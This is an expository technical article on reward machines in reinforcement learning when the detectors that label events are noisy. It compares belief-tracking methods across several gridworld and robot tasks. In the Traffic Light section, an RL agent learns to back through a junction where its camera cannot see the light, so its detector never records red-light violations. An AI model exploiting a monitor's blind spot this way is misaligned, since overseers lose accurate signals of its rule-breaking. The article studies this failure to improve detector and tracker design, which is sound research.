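These expectations are for a robot that takes its beliefs at face value, but the robots in the experiment learned from rewards. Li and colleagues trained them with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every step. They used linear function approximation, so each estimate is a sum of several learned parts instead of a separate entry in a table. Training lasted 1 million steps, with a random action one time in five. Every 10,000 steps, Li and colleagues switched off the random actions and recorded one episode. One is enough because the world and the learned policy are deterministic. The learning curves average eight runs.

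The robots also had six bits of memory, which recorded whether they had already dug in each of the six cells with a belief above zero. An "oracle" robot that knew the true machine state served as an upper limit. Another robot had the six bits but no estimate of the machine state, and it made little progress.

The learned behaviours, which Li and colleagues describe in an appendix, match the calculation closely:

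- With hard tracking, the robot typically dug at the nearby pyrite cell and went straight to the depot.
- With independent updating, it dug repeatedly in the same places before going to the depot.
- With history-based tracking, it dug in several different cells and then went to the depot.

The history-based robot learned about as fast as the oracle and performed about as well in the end. Li and colleagues don't specify which cells the independent updater dug repeatedly. This matters because digging a gold cell again only wastes a step, while digging a pyrite cell again makes the robot more confident in a false belief.

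They also compared the trackers on 100 episodes generated by a random policy, scoring each tracker by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true machine state. History-based tracking was the most accurate here too, so its advantage doesn't depend on how well Q-learning went.

In the 2022 version of the experiment, Li and colleagues vary the detector's error and find that hard tracking fails suddenly as the error grows. They interpolate linearly between perfect beliefs (1 for gold and 0 for everything else) at ε = 0 and noisy beliefs at ε = 1. In one condition the errors are spread fairly evenly over the cells, and in the other a single cell without gold gets a false positive belief. Each move in this version carries a penalty of 0.05, and the discount factor is 0.97.

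Hard tracking did well as long as the belief for every cell stayed on the correct side of the cut-off, and failed as soon as one crossed it. On the later map, the same parameter ε would give the worse pyrite cell a belief of 0.6ε, which passes the 0.5 cut-off when ε reaches about 0.83. Just below that value, hard tracking makes no mistakes. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot dug the same hole again. The version that counts only first digs was much less affected by errors in the beliefs.

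### Why true rewards did not correct the robot

Every time the robot took pyrite to the depot, it got zero reward for the delivery and lost reward for the moves it made. It kept taking pyrite there even after a million steps of correct rewards.

The gold is in the same four cells in every episode, and the agent can fully observe the state of the world. Li and colleagues prove that, under these conditions of full observation, also showing an agent the true labels would not change which behaviour is optimal. In principle, a record of where it had been and dug would have been enough for the agent to act optimally.

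They attribute the hard tracker's behaviour to false certainty: after digging at the 0.6 cell, the robot is certain it has gold. This probably affects learning because Q-learning estimates an action's value partly from the value of the situation that follows. The robot walks home through the same situations, such as "next to the depot, has gold", whether it dug up pyrite or real gold, but only the trips with real gold give a reward of 1. The estimates for these situations therefore average over both kinds of trip, which raises the estimated value of digging pyrite. The zero rewards from pyrite lower the average, but they lower it for real gold too, and the pyrite is still closer.

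The six memory bits should have helped the robot tell these trips apart, but the formula Li and colleagues give passes all six through the same learned term and averages the results to make the estimate. Taken literally, this means the robot can work out how many of the six cells it has dug but not which ones, so it can't distinguish one dig in pyrite from one dig in gold. This may also partly explain why the robot with only the six bits did so badly.

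So the reward was correct even though the robot's memory was wrong. If the detector had determined the reward, delivering pyrite from the 0.6 cell would have produced a reward of 1. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), a later framework from the same group, rewards come from symbol meanings that a model learned from data, so a mistake about gold could make the reward wrong too.

It would be wrong to blame the update rules alone for what happened in Gold Mining. Given a perfect detector, all three trackers would have followed the machine correctly on this map. (In tasks where the agent cannot see everything, independent updating can go wrong even with an ideal detector, as the Kitchen experiment shows.)

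### Missing real gold

A missed detection does much less harm here than a false one. Suppose the robot digs up gold and the detector fails to register it. The true machine moves to *has gold* while û stays at *searching*, so the robot goes on digging. The next gold cell is one move away. The extra move and dig subtract 0.02, and discounting removes about 2% of the final reward, for a total loss of roughly 0.04. Even if the robot stops searching and goes to the depot, it gets the full reward of 1, because the reward depends on what it actually carries.

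If a false detection sends the robot to the depot, the robot loses the whole reward, which is worth as much as 50 moves. If misses are independent, a detector that misses half of all real gold still registers some after two digs on average.

This comparison is inferred from the machine and its payoffs, since Li and colleagues did not test missed gold on its own. It also assumes that the detector is right about the next cell. The beliefs in this task are fixed, so a hard tracker that misses the gold in a cell once will miss it there every time. If all four gold cells had beliefs below 0.5, û would never leave *searching*. In the 2022 version, the hard-tracking robot chooses its action from its position and û alone. Neither changes when it digs and the detector registers nothing, so a robot that has learned to dig in that cell will keep digging there for the rest of the episode, even though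 it already has the gold. In the 2024 version, one of the robot's memory bits changes after the first dig, so it could then choose a different action.

Hard tracking therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. On the 2024 map, a cut-off of 0.7 would have made hard tracking perfect by rejecting the pyrite at 0.6 and accepting the gold at 0.8. A cut-off of 0.9 would have rejected all the gold.

Parac and colleagues tried these same two cut-offs in a coffee task where the agent also had to learn the reward machine. They set the sensors so that a positive reading meant an 80% chance that the proposition was true. The agent did well with a cut-off of 0.7, but with 0.9 it rejected every proposition and could not learn a machine. Thresholding therefore worked only if someone already knew roughly how far to trust the sensors, whereas belief updating worked without any cut-off.

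## Traffic Light: an unseen violation makes an unsafe route attractive

Traffic Light is another task from Li and colleagues. The harmful error here is a missed detection rather than a false one, as it was in Gold Mining, and the agent can cause this missed detection by driving backwards.

The environment is a gridworld road with home at one end, a package at the other, and a junction with a traffic light in between. The agent can drive forwards, drive backwards, wait or make a U-turn. Its only camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it backs into the junction. The light stays green for a random time, turns yellow for one step, then stays red for a random time. Being in the junction on yellow counts as safe, so an agent that checks for green before it enters never breaks the rule.

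### The machine and its late penalty

The reward machine has to track whether the agent has the package and whether the agent has ever been in the junction while the light was red, so it needs four states and a final state.

| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *outbound* | package | *carrying* | 1 |
| *outbound* | red | *outbound, violation* | 0 |
| *outbound, violation* | package | *carrying, violation* | 1 |
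| *carrying* | red | *carrying, violation* | 0 |
| *carrying* | home | *done* | 1 |
| *carrying, violation* | home | *done* | −1 |

The effect of a "red" edge is permanent, because no edge leads back to a clean record. But the agent isn't penalized immediately. The package is worth 1 either way, and the record affects the reward only when the agent arrives home. In the 2022 version of the experiment, Li and colleagues describe the penalty as a traffic ticket that comes in the mail.

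They also give a figure that makes it possible to work out what reversing is worth. An agent that crosses without any knowledge of the light meets red with probability of about 0.36. Ignoring discounting, the average rewards are:

| Plan | Chance of a violation | Average reward at home | Average total | Total if no violation ever counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for green both ways | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
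| Reverse out, wait for green coming back | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 2 |
| Reverse both ways | 0.59 | −0.18 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Reverse out, never go home | 0.36 | none | 1 | 1 |

So the penalty is large enough. One blind crossing reduces the reward by 0.72 on average, and an agent that reverses both ways would earn more by taking the package and staying where it is.

Discounting is unlikely to make crossing on red the better plan, although waiting delays both rewards and the discount factor is 0.97. The two plans differ only when the light is red. Crossing at once then gives 1 at the package and −1 at home, while waiting gives 1 at both, but later. If the trip from the package to home takes 20 steps (an assumed figure), waiting is better unless the light stays red for about another 40 steps. Such a long wait would be odd in a task where a random driver's episodes average about 50 steps.

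### A detector that always answers "no"

Hard tracking requires the detector to output yes or no at every step. At a blind crossing, "no violation" is right 64% of the time, so the detector always gives that answer there. In reverse, β is therefore 1 and α is 0.

More training can't fix this, because the picture doesn't show the colour of the light. Li and colleagues kept training the detectors on the agent's own driving while it learned, so neither a shortage of data nor unfamiliar situations can explain the errors. Even with an ideal detector, a hard tracker would be wrong after some crossings, because a single estimated state can't represent a probability of 0.36.

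An average error rate hides the problem. Suppose the detector catches every violation the agent commits while driving forwards and none of those it commits in reverse. If a random driver commits half of its violations in reverse, a test on random driving would measure a recall of 50%. Once the agent has learned to reverse every time, the detector's recall on its trips is zero. In the earlier formulas, β was a property of the sensor, but here it depends on the policy.

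To reliably get a "no" from the detector, the agent must also avoid looking at the light before it crosses, because the detector receives the whole history of observations. If the agent saw red, turned round and backed through, a good detector would probably still report a violation.

The cut-off matters as much as it did in Gold Mining, but in the opposite direction. There, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would have rejected the pyrite. Here, lowering it to 0.3 would make the detector report a violation at every blind crossing. That report would be false 64% of the time, and yet it would remove the reason to reverse. (If red lights were more common than not, the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have the same effect.)

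### Why the true penalty did not teach the agent to wait

With hard tracking, the agent learned to back through the junction to fetch the package, including when the light was red. With either independent belief updating or history-based tracking, it learned to face the junction, wait for green and complete the task.

All of these agents trained on the true reward. The hard-tracking agent received −1 at home after a real violation, but its estimated state was then *carrying*, the same as after a clean trip. If it reverses on half of its outward trips, the average reward for arriving home in that estimated state is 0.64, which is too high for trips with a blind crossing (0.28 on average) and too low for clean trips (1). Good and bad trips are blended in the same way in Gold Mining.

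The training method made the effect of the delay worse. The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improves a neural network policy in small updates. PPO evaluates an action using the later differences between what the agent predicted and what it got. With the published settings, each difference loses about 8% of its weight for every step between it and the action (0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92). If home is 30 steps after the outward crossing, the penalty counts at about 9% of its size when PPO evaluates the decision to reverse, while the time saved by not waiting counts almost in full.

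With independent updating, the tracked probability of a violation jumps from 0 to 0.36 at a blind crossing, and the policy receives that number as input. Once the agent has learned how much reward to expect when it reaches home with this belief, its predicted reward falls in the junction itself, immediately after the action responsible. The method usually errs by counting related readings as fresh evidence, but this does little harm here. If the agent spends three blind steps in the junction, the belief rises to 0.74 instead of staying nearer 0.36, which only makes reversing look worse than it is.

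Reversing also has no obvious disadvantage. An agent that starts facing the road needs one U-turn, either at home before it sets off or at the package before it comes back.

Once a violation has or hasn't occurred, either kind of error can reduce the agent's reward by 1 in this machine. If the tracker misses a real violation, the agent goes home and gets −1, when staying away would have given 0. If the tracker records a false violation and the agent acts on it, the agent stays away and gives up a reward of 1. Missed violations are dangerous because they affect later episodes by removing the difference between the safe route and the unsafe one from the agent's memory. This difference disappears completely if the tracker misses the violation every time the agent takes a certain route, whereas a rare random miss would barely reduce it.

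Giving the agent the true labels would create a different loophole. If it learned that it had just run a red light, it could keep its reward of 1 for the package and never go home. This raises the average value of a blind outward crossing from 1.28 to 1.64, though waiting for green is still worth 2. The example illustrates a theorem in the 2024 paper that giving the true labels to an agent that can't observe everything can change which behaviour is optimal.

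### How the image-based experiments were run

Traffic Light shares its design with the Kitchen and Colour Matching tasks. Li and colleagues trained each kind of agent eight times per task and averaged the learning curves. To train the detectors, they first collected 2,000 episodes per task from a random policy, which came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They labelled every step with the true propositions and the true machine state. All the detectors learned from equivalent data, so no tracking method had an advantage in training data.

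Precision and recall were measured on a separate set of 100 random episodes. The propositions that matter most for decisions, including running a red light, were the uncertain ones.

Li and colleagues scored each tracker by log-probability on the same 100 episodes, as in Gold Mining. A hard tracker that is wrong assigns probability 0 to the true state, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so they set a floor at ln 0.01, or about −4.6. After one blind crossing, a tracker that gives a violation a probability of 0.36 would score −0.65 on average, and a hard tracker −1.66. The gap depends partly on the floor. History-based tracking was the most accurate in every task, and its agents learned about as fast as the oracle and performed about as well by the end.

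Recurrent PPO, which has a memory but no information from the reward machine, made little progress on any of the three tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent needs the structure of the task, but the result probably slightly understates how much memory can help. In their settings, training passes corrections back through the memory over only four steps, and the junction is presumably many more steps than that from the front door. This limit may also be why the hard-tracking agent in the 2024 version, which had a memory too, never learned to remember that it had reversed. The history-based tracker had the same limit, but it had the correct machine state as a training target at every step, so it didn't have to connect the junction with a reward much later.

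In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues gave these policies only the current picture and the tracked state, so all their information about the past came from the tracker. Hard tracking also failed on Traffic Light in that version.

### An agent can also avoid errors

In Colour Matching, the agent's choices made the detector more reliable. A simulated robot car reads the name of one of 18 possible colours, then has to touch the pillar of that colour and enter a portal. The right pillar and the portal each give a reward of 1, and touching a wrong pillar carries a penalty of 0.2.

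On random episodes, only history-based tracking followed the machine state accurately. Yet agents learned the task well with each of the three methods. Li and colleagues explain that the detectors were least certain when the car stayed near the distance at which a pillar starts to count as touched, and a trained agent could avoid this by driving closer.

Accuracy on random episodes was therefore a poor guide to success in both tasks, but for opposite reasons. The car gained nothing by making the detector uncertain, because an uncertain detection of a touch is no better than a certain one. In Traffic Light, the agent reached the package sooner by taking a route on which the detector was uncertain. Tests of a detector should therefore include the situations that a reward-seeking agent has reason to visit.

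### Vision-language models as detectors

Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, as a ready-made detector for Traffic Light. They showed it pictures of the grid and asked for the colour of the agent's cell in a single word. With both hard tracking and independent updating, its answers led to estimates of the machine state that were nearly as accurate as those from the detector trained on true labels, and much more accurate than those from a network with random weights.

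That 2024 result was for tracking on random episodes, and no agent was trained on GPT-4o's answers. A newer model would misread fewer pictures, but it would still have to guess the colour of a light outside the picture.

Later systems differ in where their detector gets its information. ARM-FM (2025), which Parac, Ardon and colleagues contrast with their own work, derives the detector from the environment's source code. Such a detector could look up the colour of the light whichever way the agent faced, but a real road has no source code. RM-VLM, the system that Parac, Ardon and colleagues built, works from images, using a smaller network trained on Gemma-4-31B's labels. They compared four ways of tracking the machine state on tasks for a simulated robot arm:

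| Task | Hard tracking | Independent updating | Update using measured error rates | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The figures are success rates. Unlike in Traffic Light, independent updating was no better than hard tracking on any of these tasks. The third method, which also uses knowledge of which propositions can hold together, matched the true labels on three of the four. (The detector generates the reward in this system too, so a low score can come from bad tracking, bad rewards or both.)

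"Close and lock both" is the only task that depends on recognising a closed drawer and a closed window. The smaller network's precision and recall imply that it labelled the window "fully open" in 38% of the frames where it was fully open and 30% of the frames where it wasn't, which is hardly better than guessing. For this task, missing an open window amounts to falsely detecting a closed one. But the window is visible in the image, so a better model could presumably learn to recognise whether it is open.

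The RM-VLM update also handles random errors well. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped 2% of the labels in GeoGrid, their update succeeded in 79% of episodes on the Logic task and 85% on Safety, compared with 55% and 70% for hard tracking.

As with the one bad cell in Gold Mining, though, average error rates would not reveal a blind spot. Suppose the detector with 50% recall from the earlier example never reports a false violation. After a report of "no violation", the update would put the chance of a violation at 0.22, both for a careful crossing on green, where the true chance is 0, and for a blind crossing, where it is 0.36. The tracked state would again be the same for both routes, so the policy could not tell from it which one the agent had taken. A detector that gave a separate probability for each picture, or could answer "can't see the light", would distinguish the two routes.

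## Kitchen: repeated uncertain readings make unfinished chores look done

In Traffic Light, independent belief updating overestimated the chance of a violation, which only made the agent more careful. In Kitchen, another task from Li and colleagues, the same overcounting keeps the agent from doing its chores, even though the detector's probabilities are all correct.

The agent is a cleaning robot that starts in the foyer of a gridworld house. It has three chores: washing the dishes, wiping the stove and emptying the trash. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, and the robot can't see which ones are until it enters the kitchen. It does a chore by moving onto the right square. Leaving the house ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 if all three chores are done. Opening the kitchen door costs 0.05, and so does each chore. (In the 2022 version, the robot pays even for washing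 clean dishes.)

On average, two chores need doing, so a robot that cleans properly loses 0.15 and ends with a reward of 0.85, ignoring discounting. The kitchen is already clean in one episode out of 27, so a robot that leaves immediately averages 0.04.

The reward machine has nine states, one for each of the eight possible sets of finished chores and one for having left. Each chore has a proposition that is true whenever the chore is done, whether or not the robot can see it. The machine adds a chore to its set when it gets a report that the chore is done and never removes one, so it works like three "eventually" machines running side by side.

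### Ten steps in the foyer

At every step the robot spends in the foyer, the best possible detector gives each chore a 1/3 chance of being done. This is correct because, over many episodes, the dishes are clean in a third of them at step 1, and in the same third at step 10 if the robot has stayed outside the kitchen.

Independent updating treats each of these readings as new evidence. Each step moves a third of the remaining "not done" probability to "done", so after t steps the belief that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)^t, and the belief that all three are done is (1 − (2/3)^t)^3.

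| Readings from the foyer | Belief that the dishes are done | Belief that all three chores are done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4% |
| 2 | 56% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 52% |
| 10 | 98% | 95% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| True figure, at any step | 33% | 4% |

In Kitchen, whether the dishes start clean is settled at random once, before the robot moves, and all the readings are about that one outcome. As Li and colleagues point out, dirty dishes stay dirty at the next step unless the robot washes them. The calculation would be right if the state of the dishes were redrawn at random at every step and one clean step were enough.

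This is the same false-credit formula, with 1/3 in place of α, the rate of false reports. But this detector makes no false reports, so a better one can't help. Further training could at best bring the outputs closer to 1/3.

The error also occurs only because the machine never moves backward. Suppose it instead moved at each step to the state matching the chores done at that moment, even if there were fewer than before. With true labels, it would pass through the same states, because finished chores stay finished in this house. With uncertain labels and independent updating, its belief would depend only on the latest reading, so it would stay at 33% for each chore and 4% for all three instead of rising with repeated readings.

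### What the robots learned

With independent updating, the robot wandered around outside the kitchen and did not complete the chores. In the 2022 version, where training ran for 10 million steps, Li and colleagues say this method completely failed to learn the task. With either history-based tracking or hard tracking, the robot went in and did the remaining chores.

A robot that trusted the independent updater's belief would have good reason to stay out of the kitchen. With this task's discount factor of 0.99, it would expect a return of about 0.87 from waiting twelve steps in the foyer and then leaving, which is more than the 0.85 it could get from cleaning even if cleaning took no time. The true average return for waiting and leaving is 0.03.

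The robots were trained on true rewards, though, so they could have learned that leaving a dirty kitchen rarely earns a reward. They probably didn't because the tracked state had stopped being informative. After about ten steps it reads "all done" whether or not the kitchen is clean, so each chore brings an immediate penalty of 0.05 and no change in the tracked state. The reward comes only at the exit, where the tracked state is the same for a robot that has cleaned and one that has loitered. As in Traffic Light, the policies had little or no other memory with which to distinguish the two.

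### Why rounding helped this time

In the foyer, hard tracking rounds the 1/3 probability that a chore is done down to "not done" at every step. So outside the kitchen, its detector misses every finished chore (β = 1) and never reports an unfinished one as done (α = 0). The detector of the car that reverses through the junction has the same error rates. Hard tracking's estimate that no chore is done is right in only 30% of episodes.

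Mistaking a finished chore for an unfinished one does little harm because the error doesn't last. The robot then has a reason to enter the kitchen, where it can see any finished chore, and the machine moves to the correct state. In the worst case, all three chores were done from the start, and the robot makes an unnecessary trip and loses 0.05 in reward.

| Task | Uncertain event | Detector's probability | Hard tracking rounds it to | Result with hard tracking | Result with independent updating |
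|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | The nearer pyrite cell holds gold | 0.6 | Gold | Takes pyrite to the depot | Digs the same cells again |
| Traffic Light | The light is red at a blind crossing | 0.36 | No violation | Reverses through red lights | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | A chore is done, judged from the foyer | 0.33 | Not done | Goes in and cleans | Stays outside |

Rounding discards the same kind of information in all three tasks, but its effect depends on where the agent goes as a result. In Kitchen, the rounded answer leads the robot to the one place where it can check whether that answer is right, while in the other two tasks the agent heads for its reward and never finds out whether the answer was right.

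Hard tracking also benefited from each chore's starting probability of being done happening to fall below the cut-off. If that probability were 0.6, the first reading would round to "done" for all three chores and the machine would latch. The robot would then have no reason to enter the kitchen, although it would be clean in only 22% of episodes. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would cause the same failure with the original probabilities. In Traffic Light, the same change would have removed the reason to reverse.

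Hard tracking did not succeed by being accurate, either. On Li and colleagues' log-probability score, the correct belief for a robot in the foyer would average −1.9 and hard tracking −3.2. Independent updating would average −4.3 after ten readings, close to the floor of −4.6, because by then it puts nearly all its probability on a state that is true in one episode out of 27. The random episodes used for scoring averaged about 200 steps, which is plenty of time for the belief to become this concentrated.

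### No detector can repair independent updating

Li and colleagues define a property, consistency, that separates the faults of a tracker from the faults of its detector. A tracker is consistent if there is some detector with which it always arrives at the true probabilities, that is,

ũₜ(u) = Pr(uₜ = u | hₜ) for every machine state u and every history hₜ.

This test is lenient because the detector can be any function of the history, and its outputs don't have to be accurate probabilities for the propositions. A tracker that fails the test would therefore fail with every detector.

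All three trackers pass if the agent can observe the world fully, because an ideal detector can then determine the true labels or, for history-based tracking, the true machine state. If the agent can't observe the world fully, only history-based tracking passes, because its detector predicts the machine state directly and an ideal one outputs the right-hand side of the definition.

Both counterexamples use the same small world, where a coin toss at the start decides whether proposition A is true or false and the agent cannot change it. The reward machine for "eventually A" has two states, *waiting* and *done*. If the agent never observes anything informative, the correct belief in *done* is 0.5 for the rest of the episode. Hard tracking can only assign 0 or 1, so it gets this belief wrong.

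For independent updating, Li and colleagues add a 50% chance at each step that the observation reveals whether A is true. Suppose the agent gets a blank observation and then one that reveals A to be false.

1. After the blank observation, the correct belief is 0.5 for *waiting* and 0.5 for *done*. A consistent tracker must match this.
2. After the second observation, the agent knows that A was never true, so the correct belief in *done* is 0.
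3. Independent updating computes the new belief in *done* as the old one plus whatever moves over from *waiting*. No edge leads out of *done*, so the result is at least 0.5 whatever the detector's output.

In Kitchen, the robot can't see from the foyer whether the dishes are done. If it enters the kitchen after five readings and finds them dirty, its belief that they are done stays at 87% even as it looks at them.

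Independent updating overcounts repeated readings in this task, and it also can't lower the belief. A detector could prevent the overcounting by misreporting its probabilities, giving 1/3 on the first step and 0 on every later step in the foyer, which would hold the belief at 1/3. (Gold Mining's rule that only the first dig counts works the same way.) But no detector output can make the belief fall from 1/3 to 0, as it should when the robot sees dirty dishes.

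A full Bayesian calculation would keep a probability for each combination of world state and machine state. Seeing dirty dishes would rule out every combination in which the dishes were clean from the start, along with the probability those combinations gave to *done*. Independent updating keeps probabilities only for the machine states, so it has no record of which world states the belief in *done* depended on.

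The newer update from Parac and Ardon can move probability back to earlier machine states. It weights each state by how likely the detector's report would be in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This requires a list of which propositions should hold in each state, which a language model can supply by sorting propositions into lasting ones, such as "the drawer is open", and momentary ones. If the belief that the dishes are done is 50%, and the detector is right 95% of the time whether or not they are done, a report of "not done" cuts the belief to about 5%. The update still counts repeated reports as separate evidence, so a detector that kept reporting "not done" from the foyer would wrongly drive the belief towards zero. In Kitchen, though, underestimating the probability that a chore is done would be harmless.

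Small chances of wrongly moving forward can do as much damage as large ones. When Parac and Ardon flipped GeoGrid's labels at random, independent updating succeeded in 91% of Logic episodes with no flips, 74% with a flip rate of 0.5%, and none with 2%, where hard tracking still managed 55%. They blame independent updating's flat prior. If that means treating a proposition as equally likely to be true or false before each reading, then at a 2% flip rate the method assigns a 2% chance that something was there after every "nothing here" reading. Over 30 such readings, its estimate that something was there at least once rises to 45%. The cause differs from Kitchen's because these errors really are independent and the detector's probabilities are wrong, but the forward-only machine accumulates the small probabilities in the same way. On the Safety task, at the same 2% flip rate, independent updating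 succeeded in 75% of episodes and hard tracking in 70%, so neither method is reliably better.

### What history-based tracking needs

Kitchen is a small simulated house where chores stay done. In a real house, somebody might use a plate after the robot has checked the sink. A reward machine that never removes a chore from its set of finished chores would then be wrong, even with perfect labels.

History-based tracking also trained its network on the true machine state at every step, which might not be available for a real robot. A simulator can report whether the dishes are clean while the robot is in the foyer. In a real house, someone would have to check the kitchen or install a camera there. Labelling in hindsight might work, but only for episodes in which the robot enters the kitchen, because whatever it finds there must also have been true while it was outside.

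The network also predicts the states of one particular machine, so adding a fourth chore would raise the number of states from 9 to 17 and require new training. A detector for "the dishes are done" would still work unchanged. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that some transitions may be too rare in real data for a network to learn. Even in Kitchen, a training set of 2,000 episodes would contain only about 74 in which all three chores were done from the start.

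## CookieWorld and SymbolWorld: noise added after training

In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained agents with perfect labels until they solved their tasks every time, then added noise to the labels and counted how often the agents still succeeded. The agents in Gold Mining, Traffic Light and Kitchen, by contrast, were trained with the same kind of imperfect detector that they were later tested with.

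The CookieWorld and SymbolWorld tasks come from *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021). In both, a hallway connects an orange, a blue and a green room, and the agent sees only the room it is in.

In CookieWorld, pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the blue or green room. Eating the cookie earns the agent a reward of 1. If the agent presses the button again before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears in a room chosen the same way.

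In SymbolWorld, the orange room displays one of three symbols, sometimes with an arrow. The agent has to collect that symbol from the room the arrow points to, or from either side room if there is no arrow. It receives a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for a wrong one.

For each task, ten agents learned with a neural-network version of QRM (Q-learning for reward machines), which keeps a separate policy for each machine state. The reward machines were handcrafted and correct. Each agent then played 1,000 test episodes of at most 500 steps at each noise level.

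### How the noise works

At each step, the noise changes the label with probability η, the noise level. It picks one event at random from the label and one from the full list of propositions. If the two are the same, it deletes the event from the label. Otherwise, it replaces the first with the second.

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023), a master's thesis on the same experiments, lists eight propositions for CookieWorld and 13 for SymbolWorld, so deletions are fairly rare. In the CookieWorld hallway, where the label is just "hallway", one change in eight is a deletion, and the other seven each combine a missed detection with a false one. A noise level of 10% therefore means a β of 10% for "hallway" and an α of 1.25% for each other proposition.

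| Noise level | CookieWorld success | Steps to success | SymbolWorld success | Steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 36 | 100% | 19 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 36 | 99.9% | 19 |
| 10% | 84.2% | 37 | 99.3% | 19 |
| 30% | 61.4% | 41 | 96.6% | 20 |
| 50% | 45.2% | 45 | 92.9% | 22 |

In CookieWorld, every failed episode ran to the 500-step limit and earned no reward, while in SymbolWorld, failed episodes ended after about 20 steps, always with the agent at a wrong symbol and a reward of −1.

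### CookieWorld: waiting in the wrong room

The CookieWorld machine has five states: *no cookie*, *somewhere*, *in blue*, *in green* and *eaten*.

- From *no cookie*, the label "orange room, button pressed" leads to *somewhere*.
- From *somewhere*, "green room, cookie" leads to *in green*. So does "blue room" on its own, because a cookie that isn't in the blue room must be in the green one. The mirror-image labels lead to *in blue*.
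- From *in blue* or *in green*, eating the cookie in that room leads to *eaten*, and pressing the button leads back to *somewhere*.

Labels have to match exactly. If the noise changes "orange room, button pressed" in any way, the machine stays where it is.

Under the second rule, a wrong label in the hallway can send the agent to the wrong room. Suppose the agent has pressed the button, the cookie is in the blue room, and the noise turns "hallway" into "blue room". The machine moves to *in green*, as it would after a visit to an empty blue room. The agent goes to the green room and finds nothing there. The detector may now correctly report "green room" at every step, but *in green* has no edge for that label.

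More noise can't free the agent either, because it replaces one event with at most one other and so can't turn "green room" into the two-event label for a button press. The agent has to walk back to the orange room and press the button.

Working through the machine gives the following errors, with the chance of each at a single reading where it is possible:

| Error | Chance | Effect | Would pressing the button fix it? |
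|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a button press | η | The machine stays in *no cookie* | Yes, and the agent does press again |
| False button press, before any real one | η/16 | The agent looks for a cookie that doesn't exist | Yes, but the agent has no reason to go back |
| "Hallway" becomes an empty side room | η/4 | The machine picks a room, which is wrong half the time | Yes, but the agent has no reason to go back |
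| Misreading on entering the cookie's room | 3η/16 | The machine places the cookie in the other room | Yes, but the agent has no reason to go back |
| False report of eating the cookie | η/16 | The machine enters *eaten* | No, because *eaten* has no exit |

In practice, most of these errors last for the rest of the episode because the agent never goes back to press the button. They don't latch in the strict sense, since a later press would undo them.

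(The last error may have done no harm in these tests. SymbolWorld's machine can enter its final state in the same way, after a false report of collecting a symbol. If that had left agents stranded, some SymbolWorld episodes would have run out of time, and none did.)

A targeted attack in the thesis confirms the first row. When Nodari hid only the first unbroken run of button-press labels, no CookieWorld agent failed, because the agents moved away and pressed the button again. All of them failed when he hid every button press. About 73% of the labels in those episodes were hidden button presses, so the agents evidently spent most of their time pressing the button even though it worked.

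The hallway error alone comes close to explaining the success rates at low noise. If the agent spends h steps in the hallway while the machine is in *somewhere*, the chance that a false reading sends it to the wrong room is

½ × (1 − (1 − η/4)^h).

With h = 14, the formula gives failure rates of 1.7% at 1% noise and 15% at 10% noise, against measured rates of 1.7% and 15.8%. The value of h is fitted, but 14 is plausible for a task that takes 36 steps. At 50% noise, the formula gives 42%, while the measured rate is 54.8%. Hallway errors alone cannot make more than half of episodes fail, because half of the false guesses are right. The other errors in the table probably account for much of the difference.

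Toro Icarte and colleagues identify the hallway as the difficult part of these tasks because the agent has to remember what it has seen through a long run of identical observations. In CookieWorld, the reward machine provides that memory, but a detection error at any of those observations can corrupt it.

Detection errors would be harder to recover from in Nodari and Cerutti's motivating example. A small drone uses a speech synthesiser to impersonate a wanted man's follower at an intercom, then searches two rooms for the man himself. Its reward machine is almost the same as CookieWorld's but has no equivalent of pressing the button again.

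### SymbolWorld: one wrong instruction

The SymbolWorld machine has a start state, a final state, and one state for each of the nine possible instructions (three symbols, each with a left arrow, a right arrow or no arrow). The first valid instruction label moves the machine from the start state to one of these nine states. After that, only collecting a symbol has any effect.

Nodari and Cerutti give an example in which the instruction is to collect the club from the left room:

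1. The agent enters the orange room, and the correct label is "orange room, club, left".
2. The noise replaces "club" with "spade", and the machine moves to the state for collecting the spade from the left room.
3. At the next step the label is correct again. The machine has no edge for it, because it has already left the start state.
4. The agent walks to the left room, collects the spade and receives −1.

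Even if every later label is correct, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal from step 2 onwards.

A change to the label rarely produces a different valid instruction. The label has three events, each with 13 possible replacements, so there are 39 equally likely changes. Only four give a different instruction, two by changing the symbol and two by changing the arrow. After any of the other 35, the machine stays in the start state, and the next reading can correct the error.

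Some wrong instructions are also harmless. If either room would do and the machine registers "left", the agent still succeeds. Assuming that all nine instructions are equally likely, and that an agent told "either room" picks the required one half the time, three of the four wrong instructions lead to failure on average. The failure rate should then be

3η / (39 − 35η).

| Noise level | Predicted failures | Measured failures |
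|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Nothing in this formula is fitted to the results, so it is good evidence that misread instructions caused nearly all the failures.

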